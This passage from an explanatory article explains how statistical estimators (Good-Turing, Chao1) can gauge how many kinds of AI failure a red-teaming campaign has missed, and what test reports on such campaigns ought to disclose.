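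where *f*₁ is the number of classes found once and *n* is the number of findings. To see why, imagine shuffling the findings and looking at whichever comes last. It would have been new at that point only if no other finding shared its class, which is true of 12 findings out of 400.

The Chao1 estimate gives the total number of classes, found and unfound:

*S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 38 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 50,

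where *S* is the number of classes found and *f*₂ is the number found twice. The added term estimates the classes that testers have missed. Suppose that all rare classes are equally common, and that a campaign of this size finds each of them *λ* times on average. By the usual formula for rare events (the Poisson distribution), the numbers of classes found never, once and twice are then in the proportion 1 : *λ* : *λ*²/2. Squaring the middle number and dividing by twice the last gives back the first, whatever *λ* is. If some rare classes are much rarer than others, more will be missing than the formula suggests, so statisticians treat Chao1 as a lower bound.

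According to the two estimates, known classes account for about 97% of what testers in this campaign would find next, but about a quarter of all classes are still undiscovered. A related formula predicts that another 400 findings would reveal seven or eight of the 12 undiscovered classes.

Alan Turing devised the first estimate while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and ecologists use both to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Böhme (2018) brought them to software testing in *STADS*. He treated each path through a program's code as a species and searched for paths with a fuzzer, a tool that bombards software with automatically generated inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs on one image-processing library, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million. By the Chao1 estimate,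 the fuzzer had found 78% of the paths within its reach, so it was worth continuing. At 24 hours, the figure was about 98%, and an engineer could reasonably have stopped.

Böhme found that the estimates became more accurate the longer the fuzzer ran, but early ones can be far off. The 12-hour figures imply a total of about 6,370 paths, but the estimate after a week was 5,408, so the supposed lower bound was too high. One likely reason is that the formulas assume the chance of meeting each class stays constant, while this fuzzer concentrates on areas where it has just found something. Human testers do the same. A team could get a better estimate from testers who work separately and don't see one another's results.

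Sorting the findings requires even more care. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that leaving paraphrases in separate classes inflates the number of classes found once, and with it the estimate of what is new. If a second reviewer in the example merges 4 of the 12 classes found once into larger classes, the campaign has 34 classes, the chance of a new one falls to 2%, and the estimated total drops from 50 to about 39.

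*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies this approach to AI failures and adds a margin of error. Its upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure held at least 95% of the time in the researchers' tests, including when a language model drew up 451 failure classes and when one session could contain several failures. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) presents a related measure that counts both situations testers have never met and those they have met too rarely to be confident about.

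All these methods estimate only the harms that testers can provoke and reviewers can recognise. Böhme compares this limit to a net that cannot catch animals smaller than its mesh. A team that sends only single messages will never record a harm that takes six months to develop, so its estimate could fall from 3% to zero while that harm continues. The estimates also ignore severity, and one of the 12 missing classes could matter more than the 38 that testers found.

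### What a test report should state

About a third of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed list the risks they leave out. Gaikwad recommends that every benchmark list the languages, jurisdictions and settings it does and doesn't represent. Feffer and colleagues would also report the instructions given to testers, because finding few harms in an area may reflect those instructions as much as how the model behaves. If publishing the exact wording would help attackers, a developer can still report the instructions' length, their examples and how narrowly they defined the task. The table gives entries for an invented test.

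| What to state | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Exclusions | Children, use over more than three weeks, several agents working together |
| Instructions | A description of the product and two examples; no list of harms for the open part |
| Languages | English and Hindi with native speakers; Swahili by machine translation only |
| Users | 12 security engineers, 6 nurses and 4 teachers |
| Time span | Mostly single sessions; 10 testers used the product daily for three weeks |
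| Hours off the list | 80 of 200 |
| New classes | 400 findings in 38 classes, 12 found once and 6 twice; 5 classes in no major catalogue |

The last row needs two figures because "new" can mean new to the campaign or missing from every catalogue. Good–Turing and Chao1 deal with the first kind, and most of those classes may already be catalogued. Only the five uncatalogued classes lengthen the list. The report should also give the number of prompts behind the findings, because readers could confuse the chance that the next finding belongs to a new class with the chance that the next prompt reveals one. If testers sent 20,000 prompts to get 400 findings, the first is 12 in 400, or 3%, and the second is 12 in 20,000, or 0.06%.

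Reviewing the findings from open testing takes a lot of time. If two people each spend 15 minutes on each of 400 findings, the review takes 200 hours, which is the entire budget in the allocation model. A team that plans time only for testing will end up with many records that nobody has read.

Reviewers will also disagree about what they read. Even the three AI judges in Slater and colleagues' study agreed only moderately on the behaviour they scored. Settling each dispute by majority vote would lose information, because a reply that two nurses call dangerous and three engineers call fine probably deserves a closer look. A developer could publish the split, with the reviewers' professions, by adding one column.

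Open searches are harder to compare, because two teams with different testers, instructions and ways of sorting will produce counts that nobody can rank. Since a customer choosing between two products legitimately needs a ranking, developers should keep a fixed set of tests for comparison and report the open search separately, without merging them into one score. They should also avoid setting targets for the number of new classes, because the easiest way to meet such a target is to split old classes in two. For the same reason, the people who sort the findings should have no stake in how many classes they end up with.
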